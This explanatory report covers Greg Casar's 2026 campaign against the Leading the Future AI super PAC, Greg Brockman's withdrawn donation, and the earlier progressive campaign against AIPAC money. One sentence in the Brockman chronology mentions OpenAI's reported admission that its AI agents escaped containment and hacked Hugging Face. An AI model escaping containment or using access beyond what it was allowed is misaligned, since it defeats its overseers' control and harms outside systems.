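# Greg Casar's 2026 campaign to make AI super PAC money "as toxic as AIPAC"

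## Super PACs, AIPAC and Leading the Future

Greg Casar is a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of more than 100 left-leaning Democrats. In August 2026 he predicted that support from Leading the Future (LTF), the AI industry's largest super PAC, would become as much of a liability for Democrats as support from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC). Some Democratic candidates had already sworn off money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group. Casar and other progressives urged candidates to refuse LTF's help as well. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so refusing its help cannot mean turning down a donation.

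### What a candidate can refuse

Federal law limits contributions to candidates. For the 2026 elections, an individual could give a campaign $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and a corporation could give nothing. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) can collect up to $5,000 a year from each donor and can usually give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions because large gifts can buy favours, or look as if they do. In the same case, it struck down limits on independent expenditures, meaning money spent urging a vote for or against a candidate without consulting any campaign.

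Corporations and unions still could not pay for such spending out of their own funds until January 2010, when the Supreme Court lifted the ban in *Citizens United v. FEC*. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which administers campaign finance law.) The majority reasoned that spending which no candidate has arranged does not corrupt candidates, and that the government therefore had no good reason to restrict it. Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to the donations that pay for the spending. If independent expenditures do not corrupt, the judges held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, then neither do gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures, and they threw out the limits on those gifts. Super PACs are the committees that formed on these terms. Some groups keep an account of each kind. MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, has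 a limited account that can give to campaigns and an unlimited one for independent ads, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*

Critics of the two rulings reply that politicians notice who paid for the ads, whether or not anyone coordinated with them. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to overturn the 2010 framework, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC's presence or absence can decide who mounts a viable campaign and how the winner later votes. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and may be afraid of angering it.

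A campaign can send back a contributor's cheque or refund the money months later, and its FEC reports will show the refund. But it has nothing to return when a super PAC makes an independent expenditure, because the super PAC pays the television station or printer directly. The candidate may first see the ad when voters do. The candidate cannot agree with the super PAC on the ads' content or placement, because that would be coordination, and has no legal means of stopping the ads, because the people who pay for them have a constitutional right to run them.

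A promise to "refuse" a group's money can therefore mean three things, the first of which is returning contributions. This applies to money from ordinary PACs and from individuals, including the executives who finance a super PAC and who may also write personal cheques to campaigns up to the legal limit. A pledge to refuse contributions from LTF itself adds nothing, because the law already bars super PACs from giving to candidates.

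A candidate can also decline LTF's endorsement, but this does not stop LTF from paying for ads. Shortly before New York's June primary, the progressive group Demand Progress listed 13 LTF endorsements and 21 races with LTF spending, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

The only option left to a candidate is disavowal, which means publicly rejecting outside support that she has no legal power to stop. She gives up little by doing so, since the ads can keep running and helping her. Disavowal works, if it works at all, through embarrassment. The candidate tells voters that she does not share the donors' agenda, and warns the super PAC that its next ad may lead to a news story about who paid for it.

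### AIPAC and its super PAC

AIPAC dates from the early 1950s and for most of its history lobbied both parties without endorsing candidates, according to Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026), an NPR report. Before the 2022 elections it created an ordinary PAC and a super PAC, United Democracy Project. Howard Kohr, then AIPAC's chief executive, said the group wanted "to defend our friends, and to send a message to detractors". OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, found that United Democracy Project spent $26 million in the 2022 cycle, $37.9 million in the 2024 cycle and about $62 million in the 2026 cycle by August. In 2024 the super PAC helped unseat a prominent critic of Israel in the House. Its spokesman, Patrick Dorton, says it aims to build the largest possible bipartisan pro-Israel majority, and that this cause is as valid as any other that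 Americans organise around. A candidate who swears off AIPAC money can turn down contributions from its ordinary PAC, but LTF's network has no such committee.

### Leading the Future's donors and committees

Fortune (2025) reported that LTF started in August 2025 as a $100 million network to help AI-friendly candidates in both parties. The money came from very few people. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the committee through the end of 2025, lists $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. LTF had said the Brockmans would also give a second $25 million,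 but it did not arrive. LTF also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway as donors.

Brockman has said that he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

The LTF committee mostly collects money and passes it to its affiliates, which buy the ads. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, it sent $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of the writer Molly White's tracker, as of early December 2026, and exclude transfers within the network.

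| Committee | Purpose | Raised from donors | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Funds the other committees | $75.1 million | None |
| Think Big | Democratic races | $5.5 million | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Republican races | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Candidates who favour data centres; active from October 2026 | None | $2.5 million |

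Leading the Future has one arm for each party, so the same donors can pay for opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two examples. In Utah, a Think Big ad said the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, an American Mission ad promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Gober ad did not mention artificial intelligence, and The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI super PACs do not. A voter who sees such an ad has little reason to connect the candidate with the industry unless an opponent or a reporter points out the connection.

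The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and organises against stricter AI regulation. As a 501(c)(4), a type of tax-exempt group, it may engage in politics without disclosing its donors. The public does not know how much it has raised or from whom.

### The crypto model

LTF copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Duong (2026), writing for an advocacy coalition critical of the finance industry, points out that they also share a major funder, Andreessen Horowitz, and have spent in a handful of the same races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who wanted regulations the industry opposed, while rewarding allies and possible allies in both parties. Common Dreams puts the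 crypto industry's total spending on the 2024 elections at $245 million. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake immediately took credit: "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

Fairshake also advertised a 91 per cent win rate for 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks such numbers mean little because the network spreads small sums over many races that its candidates would have won anyway. In her breakdown of 2026, Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Brown won back a Senate seat although the industry had spent $64 million to keep him out.

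Those losses came too late to shape LTF's plans, which were based on Fairshake's 2024 reputation. White argues that the crypto committees have much of their leverage in Congress because lawmakers fear them. A super PAC with that reputation can influence a vote without spending anything on the race, if politicians believe its support helps them and its opposition hurts them. Casar's prediction assumes that Democrats could come to believe that a super PAC's support hurts them and its opposition helps them.

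### One national framework

LTF says it supports candidates who want a single national framework for AI instead of rules that differ by state. In practice this means preemption, where a federal law overrides state AI laws. The argument for preemption is that a patchwork of state laws hinders innovation and leaves companies that operate across state lines unsure which rules apply. Lonsdale adds that state legislators who "harass and slow us down" will make America lose to China. LTF denies that it wants no rules at all. It says it favours protections for children and privacy, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that it wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

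Defenders of state laws answer that states can act quickly and fit the rules to their own needs, while Congress is gridlocked. In March 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that hundreds of AI bills had stalled in the current Congress and that Republican leaders had shown no interest in regulating the technology. If Congress overrode state laws before passing federal safeguards, companies might face neither for some time. Senator Ted Cruz tried in 2025 to limit state AI laws through a budget bill, but the provision failed. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that would override state laws that "impose undue burdens", and Build American AI urged Congress to adopt it.

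Part of the AI industry backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and would keep states' authority to set them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a significant backer. Like LTF, Public First has super PACs for each party. The two networks and smaller AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). "AI money" in these elections therefore includes spending by groups that don't share LTF's aims.

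### How much LTF raised and spent

LTF has announced larger sums than its filings show. NOTUS (2026) reported that early in 2026 LTF said its whole network, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand. The super PACs' FEC filings for the same period show $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Money held by nonprofits explains part of the gap. LTF may also have counted pledges it had not yet received. In April it announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but in June Axios put the total at over $100 million.

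After the November election, Citation Needed's tally of filings came to $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million of the money raised, or 93 per cent. Half of the spending, $18.8 million, supported Republicans, and $10.6 million supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores of New York.

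On 1 October, before the election, Stan put LTF's midterm total at $55.7 million, more than the network's independent expenditures had reached two months later. The most likely explanation is that the two figures count different things. Committees also pay for staff, consultants and grants to other groups, and adding up each committee's spending counts transfers between them twice. Total spending can far exceed independent expenditures. LTF's first filing shows that it paid out $11 million in 2025, of which $10 million went to other political committees and nothing to independent expenditures.

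It is also unclear how much money the network has left. Stan, citing WIRED, puts it at just over $20 million. Citation Needed puts it at zero, which is hard to believe because the network reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election and then spent only part of it. If $20 million is right, LTF's super PACs spent about $60 million, including about $23 million on things other than independent expenditures. That money is hard to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis in The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

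## What Casar asked for, and why Greg Brockman stopped giving

On 30 September 2026, Casar said that pressure from progressives was working against LTF. He cited the decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, not to give a second $25 million that LTF had announced. But Brockman had told OpenAI's staff about that decision in June, eight weeks before Casar predicted that LTF would become toxic. Whether progressives deserve credit for it depends on what had happened by June.

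### Where the comparison came from

Usamah Andrabi compared AI money with AIPAC's before Casar did, in *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026), published in The Nation on 24 March. He is the communications director of Justice Democrats, a group that backs progressives in Democratic primaries, often against sitting members of Congress. He thought the AI companies were copying AIPAC's method by spending millions in primaries, through super PACs with uninformative names, on ads that left out the issue the donors cared about. He also thought organisers on the left had made AIPAC's money so unwelcome that record numbers of candidates were refusing it, and he wanted them to do the same to the AI industry's money.

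Andrabi's main example involved Anthropic's Jobs and Democracy PAC rather than LTF. In North Carolina's 4th district, the PAC spent over $1.6 million in the last week of the primary to help the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, against Nida Allam, whom Justice Democrats supported. Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centres and Foushee opposed one. The ads presented Foushee as a fighter against Trump and his immigration agents, and did not mention AI. Foushee won. Andrabi found the spending especially objectionable because Foushee sat on the House Democrats' commission on AI regulation. He concluded that progressives should oppose all election money from AI companies, including those that present themselves as the responsible ones.

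Andrabi also described LTF as OpenAI's super PAC, which is too simple. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. Its connection to LTF is through Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor.

Two days after the essay appeared, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wrote on X that politicians, "especially Dems", should pledge not to take AI money (Latin Times, 2026). She wrote that Democrats who accepted the money would "lose authority and trust as the public bears the cost", and that it would "end up being toxic anyway". She did not mention AIPAC. The day before, she and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to pause AI data centre development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Fox News reported that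 Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative running for Congress, agreed with her about the money. The moratorium divided Democrats, and Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania dismissed it as "China First".

Sanders made a similar appeal that spring. He urged Democrats to turn down super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI, and introduced an Abolish Super PACs Act, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

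The spending figures also encouraged people to group the two lobbies together. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) found in late May that groups tied to crypto, AI or Israel were eight of the 12 largest outside spenders in that year's House primaries. AIPAC's United Democracy Project had spent $11.6 million and LTF's Think Big $8.2 million. In June Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, told The New Republic that he was "just not afraid of them or AIPAC", where "them" meant the industry groups that might attack him over his plan for public ownership of AI companies.

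### Casar's prediction

Casar objected to super PACs before he campaigned against LTF. As caucus chair, he promoted an "affordability agenda" that targeted them along with utility companies, drug makers and oil firms' windfall profits. NOTUS's *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message* describes his view that super PACs keep politicians beholden to corporate money instead of voters.

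He applied that view to AI in an interview with the news channel MS NOW on 6 August. According to Common Dreams, he predicted that LTF and other large donors opposed to AI regulation would before long be "as toxic as AIPAC is today". He argued that more than 75 per cent of Americans want sensible AI regulation to prevent mass unemployment, mass surveillance and threats to national security. He said Democrats who clearly side with those people should win their votes, "even if it means we don't win over all the money".

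Casar accepted that refusing the money had a downside and bet that the votes gained would outweigh it. Common Dreams supported his percentage with a Gallup poll from September 2025, in which 80 per cent of adults preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people can favour regulation without choosing a candidate because of it. Voters would also have to learn who was paying for ads that rarely mention AI.

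The argument has another gap, because a Democrat could support regulation and still benefit from LTF's spending, and LTF says it also wants a national framework with guardrails. Casar's answer seems to be that Democrats must "clearly be 100% on the side of workers" and others whom AI may harm. A candidate with the industry's backing may vote for strict rules, but on this view voters have more reason to believe a promise to regulate from a candidate who refuses the money.

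### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar introduced a bill with Foushee and Sara Jacobs of California. According to Common Dreams, he did so on the day of the interview, but his press release is dated 7 August. The release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), describes a tax on large AI companies that would pay for public jobs.

A company would pay on its revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is higher. (Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.) Anyone can download and run open-weight models, often without paying the developer, so for those models the company that deploys them would pay if it used them to reduce workforce costs.

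The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, whose name recalls the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. If unemployment rose, the tax rate would rise too, to let the programme grow. Casar's office says the tax would also help offset the tax break that big companies get when they automate a job.

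Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, supported the bill, as did Demand Progress Action, the political arm of the advocacy group Demand Progress. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that the tax was a precaution that would cost little, because it will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is only partly true, because unemployment affects only the tax rate. The tax itself falls on AI sales, so it could raise a lot in a year when companies bought large amounts of AI and laid off nobody.

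Foushee's part in the bill shows that Casar's target was narrower than Andrabi's. Andrabi had used her as his example of a politician who owed her seat to the AI lobby. Casar criticized LTF and "AI billionaires that are lobbying for no regulation", which does not describe Anthropic, a backer of the rival network that wants stronger safeguards. This allowed him to work with Democrats whom other AI money had helped. It also permitted what Andrabi had complained about, because a candidate could denounce one AI super PAC while benefiting from another.

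Casar took a harder line on the technology itself as the election approached. Around the start of September, he and Sanders introduced legislation to ban AI models capable of surpassing human cognition, according to ScheerPost (2026). "Everyday folks right now, they're pissed," he told the progressive outlet MeidasTouch that week. He also signed and promoted the QuitGPT boycott organisers' pledge to refuse LTF's support.

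### "The pressure is working"

On Wednesday 30 September, The New York Times reported that Brockman and his wife Anna would not give LTF the second $25 million. Casar responded the same day, writing that "Progressives have worked hard to make LTF as toxic as AIPAC" and "now one of its biggest donors is backing out." Johnson (2026) covered the statement for Common Dreams on 1 October in *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*.

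Casar ended by telling Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money". That would rule out not just support from LTF but also personal contributions from AI executives, which a campaign can turn down, unlike LTF's spending.

He credited progressives in general, many of whom had criticised LTF before August, and did not say that his own interview had changed Brockman's mind. The chronology below draws on Stan, who summarises the reporting in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Two later additions come from Prager (2026), who covered the launch of Demand Progress's spending tracker, and from *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), which mentions the campaign staffers' letter.

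| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Brockmans give LTF $25 million of an announced $50 million |
| February 2026 | LTF tells The New York Times to expect the other $25 million in the first quarter |
| 24 and 26 March | Andrabi publishes his essay; Ocasio-Cortez calls for a pledge |
| 31 March | The first quarter ends without the second gift |
| May | Brockman says in an interview that he disagrees with some of LTF's spending decisions |
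| 1 June | OpenAI publicly distances itself from LTF |
| 10 June | Demand Progress launches AI Money Watch, its tracker of LTF's spending |
| 11 June | Brockman tells OpenAI staff that he has no plans to give more |
| July | OpenAI employees say they will pool over $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC |
| 6 August | Casar predicts that LTF will become as toxic as AIPAC |
| September | About 100 Democratic campaign staffers urge party leaders to reject LTF's money |
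| 30 September | The New York Times reports Brockman's decision; Casar says the pressure is working |

Nothing after 11 June can have caused Brockman's decision. That rules out Casar's interview, the staffers' letter and the employees' donations to the Guardrails Alliance. Much of the autumn coverage featured OpenAI's admission in July that its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that also came too late. The tracker appeared only a day before Brockman's message, so it probably had little influence on his decision.

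The missed payment in March makes it harder to judge when Brockman decided to stop giving. He may have already decided by then, in which case the essay and Ocasio-Cortez's post came too late to influence him much, or he may have only been putting off a decision, with two more months of criticism to consider. His message shows when he told his colleagues, but he may have made up his mind well before that.

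### Why Brockman stopped

Brockman never announced the decision publicly, and both his representative and LTF declined to comment to The New York Times. The best evidence of his reasons is the June message he posted on OpenAI's internal Slack. He wrote that he felt terrible that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Both complaints are about LTF's effect on OpenAI. In the passages Yildirim and Stan quote, he does not say that LTF's aims were wrong or that its support was hurting candidates.

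This points first to his own employees. Some of them had criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to The Wall Street Journal. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages, credits the staff in its headline. Its account begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement on political groups for employees.

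In that statement OpenAI said that it did not direct LTF and had no view into its operations. It also criticised groups that use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, but did not accuse LTF of this by name. Ten days later Brockman was still writing about the distraction, so the statement had not ended the argument inside the company.

Even so, "forced" may be too strong. Employees could make it unpleasant for Brockman to work among them, which matters to a company that competes for scarce researchers, but they could not stop him from spending his own money. He also left open the possibility of giving later, writing only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

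Outside critics probably had an effect too, mostly through OpenAI. LTF could "reflect on" the company only because people outside had connected the two, and OpenAI's statement acknowledged "questions around Leading the Future". The QuitGPT boycott made that connection a commercial problem by asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. By the organisers' own count, it had 700,000 pledges by 17 June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), though people who pledge to cancel may not do so. Still, OpenAI had to worry about its public reputation in a way that a venture capital firm does not.

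Much of the boycotters' anger was about Brockman's separate $25 million gift to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc., and Everything-PR led its story with that donation. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) listed him among three donors who supplied more than half of the money MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025. People who cancelled ChatGPT because OpenAI's president had helped Trump put pressure on Brockman, but they may have had no opinion about LTF or AI regulation. If so, their boycott is weak evidence that progressives had made LTF toxic.

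Brockman may also have lost some enthusiasm for LTF on his own. He said in May, before OpenAI's statement, that he disagreed with some of LTF's spending, and in the Slack message he said he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have wanted to change what LTF did, or only to repair the damage to OpenAI, but neither reading suggests that he had given up on the cause. According to Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment site that summarised his interview with WIRED, he had told the magazine that he gave to shape AI policy and had no partisan aim, and he connected the donations to OpenAI's mission. His largest earlier political donation had been $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, so he had little experience of the attention that a gift of this size attracts.

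The Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI led to the reversal. As a rival of LTF with OpenAI employees among its donors, it had an interest in saying so, but its explanation fits the dates and Brockman's own words better than Casar's does. The employees' role is the easiest to document. The progressive campaign probably helped by keeping LTF in the news and tying it to OpenAI, but nobody has shown that Brockman would have paid without the campaign.

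Brockman's case also differs from what Casar had predicted, because AIPAC became a problem for Democratic candidates worried about voters, while Brockman was a donor worried about his company. Other donors are less exposed. Andreessen and Horowitz run an investment firm with no chatbot subscribers to lose, and they made their second gift in February, while criticism of Brockman was growing. Brockman's withdrawal also did not leave LTF short of money. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's analysis, reports that LTF had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, so another $25 million might have added to its unspent cash.

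### The October reports of a $25 million gift

Three weeks after Casar's statement, headlines again connected Brockman with funding for LTF. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report of 21 October, described LTF as backed by a $25 million donation from him and his wife. A reader could easily have concluded that he had changed his mind and paid.

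He had not. Rozen was writing about the money the couple gave in 2025. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese account of the Reuters report, distinguishes that money from the second $25 million, which the Brockmans had withdrawn. The filings are consistent with this, since Citation Needed's December tally can include only one $25 million gift from the couple.

Reuters returned to the old gift because Brockman and five other technology executives had since signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement. They promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems. Meanwhile, LTF was spending millions to elect members of Congress who opposed restrictions on AI. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance suggested that some industry leaders publicly support safety rules because the rules are popular, while funding super PACs that back opponents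 of regulation.

Brockman's spokesman declined to comment on the donation. In 2025 Brockman had written on X that being in favour of AI meant taking a thoughtful approach and did not mean opposing regulation. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, repeated the group's call for a national framework. Brockman could therefore sign the safety agreement and still think his first $25 million had gone to a good cause.

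## How progressives made AIPAC support a liability

Casar compared LTF with AIPAC on 6 August 2026, the day after the Associated Press called Michigan's Democratic Senate primary for Abdul El-Sayed. AIPAC's super PAC, United Democracy Project (UDP), had spent $30 million trying to defeat him, the most it had ever spent on one race. In earlier cycles it had won Democratic primaries with far less. Since then, progressive groups had been telling Democrats for three years to refuse AIPAC's support, and the war in Gaza had made Israel deeply unpopular with the party's voters. LTF's opponents can organise in the same way, but they cannot reproduce the war's effect on voters.

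### AIPAC's record in Democratic primaries

Howard Kohr, who led AIPAC when it began spending on elections, cited the rising cost of campaigns, fierce partisanship and a vocal anti-Israel minority as reasons for the spending, according to Michigan Public. AIPAC spent mainly against Democrats it considered hostile to Israel. Moore (2024), in *‘Reject AIPAC’ Coalition Launches to Challenge the Pro-Israel Group’s Political Influence*, reports that AIPAC's super PAC, UDP, spent nearly all of its 2022-cycle money in Democratic primaries, more than any other super PAC. In a safe Democratic seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress and relatively few people vote in it, so a few million dollars of advertising can greatly affect the result.

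A separate group, Democratic Majority for Israel, had already tried this in 2021. Grim's *How Progressive Democrats Were Railroaded in the Primaries by AIPAC* describes a special House primary in Cleveland in which Nina Turner, an ally of Bernie Sanders, led the polls by about 30 points. The group spent more than $2 million against her, and she lost by five points. The ad Grim quotes attacked her for disloyalty to Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden and did not mention Israel.

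UDP's targets in 2022 included Andy Levin of Michigan, a former synagogue president who called himself a Zionist. Redistricting had forced him into a primary against another incumbent, Haley Stevens, and AIPAC spent $4 million on ads to help her win. Levin had proposed restrictions on aid to Israel, but Kohr said the reason for opposing him was his willingness to "defend and endorse" prominent critics of the US-Israel relationship. In North Carolina, UDP spent more than $2 million to help Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania survived a multimillion-dollar UDP attack that year.

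The spending also affected candidates whom AIPAC did not attack. Maxwell Frost, a first-time candidate in Florida, had spoken at a pro-Palestinian rally in 2021. One ally told Grim that Frost later hoped to keep the pro-Israel super PACs out of his race. Frost said he had known little about outside money at the time. He wrote in a position paper that conditions on aid to Israel would undermine its ability to defend itself, a view he had dropped three years later.

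In the 2024 cycle AIPAC put more than $100 million into elections and took credit for endorsing 361 winners, according to The Intercept (2025), a left-leaning news site. Less than half of that money came from UDP. AIPAC also bundles contributions, gathering donations from individual supporters and passing them to campaigns. Most members of Congress win re-election easily, so the 361 victories are weak evidence of its influence. The defeats of two incumbents, Jamaal Bowman of New York and Cori Bush of Missouri, did more for its reputation. But Dany Bahar, an economist at Brown University, told Michigan Public that AIPAC's win rate is average for a single-issue group, and that it may be less effective than other such groups because they get the same results with less money.

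### How the campaign against AIPAC worked

IfNotNow, a Jewish-led progressive group, started a "Reject AIPAC" campaign on 25 July 2023, more than two months before the war in Gaza began. It asked candidates for federal office to decline AIPAC's endorsements and contributions. Its political director, Eva Borgwardt, said in the announcement that AIPAC's endorsement should be as welcome among progressives "as the NRA or the fossil fuel lobby" (IfNotNow, 2023). Democrats already held support from the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby, against a candidate.

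Focusing on one donor let organisers make an argument that did not depend on a voter's view of Israel. AIPAC had endorsed 109 Republicans who voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election, and some of UDP's largest donors also financed Republican campaigns. In 2024 AIPAC encouraged Republicans to switch parties and vote against Bowman in the Democratic primary. A Democrat with no opinion about Gaza could still resent Republican billionaires helping to choose the party's candidates. AIPAC's supporters answer that a single-issue group has to work with friends of Israel in both parties.

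The Reject AIPAC coalition launched on 11 March 2024. Progressive Democrats of America's *Progressive Groups Unite to Launch “Reject AIPAC” Coalition* (2024), a coalition member's announcement, lists 22 groups, including Justice Democrats, the Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, IfNotNow, Jewish Voice for Peace Action and the climate group Sunrise Movement. The coalition planned to spend at least $1 million defending members of Congress whom AIPAC attacked, to lobby against AIPAC on Capitol Hill, and to collect signatures on a pledge. Mondoweiss' *Progressive orgs form ‘Reject AIPAC’ coalition ahead of 2024 election* (2024) quotes the pledge, whose signers promised "not to take endorsements or contributions from AIPAC and/or any aligned PACs".

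The pledge didn't cover super PAC ads, so the coalition set up its own committee, Reject AIPAC PAC, to counter them. The committee raised money for independent expenditures to protect Bush and Bowman, but both lost. The coalition failed in its first year as a way to win elections against AIPAC's money.

Publishing how much each politician had received worked better. Campaigns and PACs must report contributions to the FEC, but few voters read the filings. Reporters and an activist group called Track AIPAC used them to publish totals for individual politicians. The Intercept's *Facing Voter Pressure, Swing-State Democrat Swears Off AIPAC Cash* (2025), for instance, reported that Deborah Ross of North Carolina had received $41,900 from AIPAC in the 2022 cycle and $97,876 for her 2024 campaign. Foushee had received more than $800,000, including bundled donations. At a town hall in August 2025,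 she defended herself by telling voters to "check to see how much I've taken since that time," according to The Forward, a Jewish news outlet.

Organisers then asked politicians whether they would keep taking the money. IfNotNow's *What is AIPAC?* urges supporters to get every Democratic candidate for Congress "on record". Saying yes gives a primary opponent something to attack, and declining to answer looks evasive, so the easiest response is to give up a contribution that is small compared with the cost of a campaign. At a private meeting on 19 August 2025, Ross's staff told five North Carolina Democrats that she had stopped accepting AIPAC's contributions.

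By October, people outside the coalition were also pressing politicians about AIPAC money. Van Lathan, a podcast host, told Governor Gavin Newsom of California that he would not support a 2028 presidential candidate who took money from AIPAC. The New Republic reported that Newsom squirmed and kept saying "interesting".

### Who refused AIPAC's money

Three House Democrats whom AIPAC had supported swore off its contributions within about a month in summer 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gaza conflict drives some AIPAC-backed Democrats to reject 2026 cash*. More prominent Democrats followed. The explanations below come from that report, The Intercept, The Forward, Jewish Insider's *Seth Moulton says he will return, reject AIPAC donations in Senate campaign* (2025), Hidabroot and Jewish Insider's *Ro Khanna signs pledge from antisemitic group TrackAIPAC to win endorsement* (2026).

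| Politician | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Morgan McGarvey, Kentucky | August 2025 | Said only that "we no longer take AIPAC money" |
| Rep. Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | August 2025 | Pointed voters to her recent record on Gaza |
| Rep. Deborah Ross, North Carolina | August 2025 | Her office confirmed the refusal for the 2026 cycle |
| Rep. Seth Moulton, Massachusetts | October 2025 | AIPAC had aligned itself "too closely" with Benjamin Netanyahu's government |
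| Sen. Cory Booker, New Jersey | Early 2026 | Politicians should not take money from any PAC |
| Sen. Chris Murphy, Connecticut | Early 2026 | AIPAC was running ads against him |
| Rep. Ro Khanna, California | June 2026 | Taxes should pay for needs at home instead of foreign wars |

Newsom, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and several other possible presidential candidates also rejected AIPAC's support. Most of these politicians gave up little. Moulton, who was starting a Senate campaign, promised to return his donations from AIPAC, but the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Seth Moulton Pledged to Return AIPAC Money* found that he was returning $35,000 of the nearly $85,000 he had received. Shapiro said he had never taken AIPAC's money or asked for its support. AIPAC says it has never given directly to presidential campaigns, so presidential candidates who refuse its contributions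 may be refusing money they would not have received.

Some on the left objected that refusing AIPAC's money let politicians look critical of Israel without changing how they voted. An essay in Common Dreams criticized Booker and Senators Ruben Gallego, Mark Kelly and Raphael Warnock for planning to reject the money after voting to support $8.8 billion in weapons for Israel. But in April 2026, 40 of the 47 Senate Democrats, including Booker, Gallego and Kelly, voted to block arms sales to Israel, according to Axios (2026).

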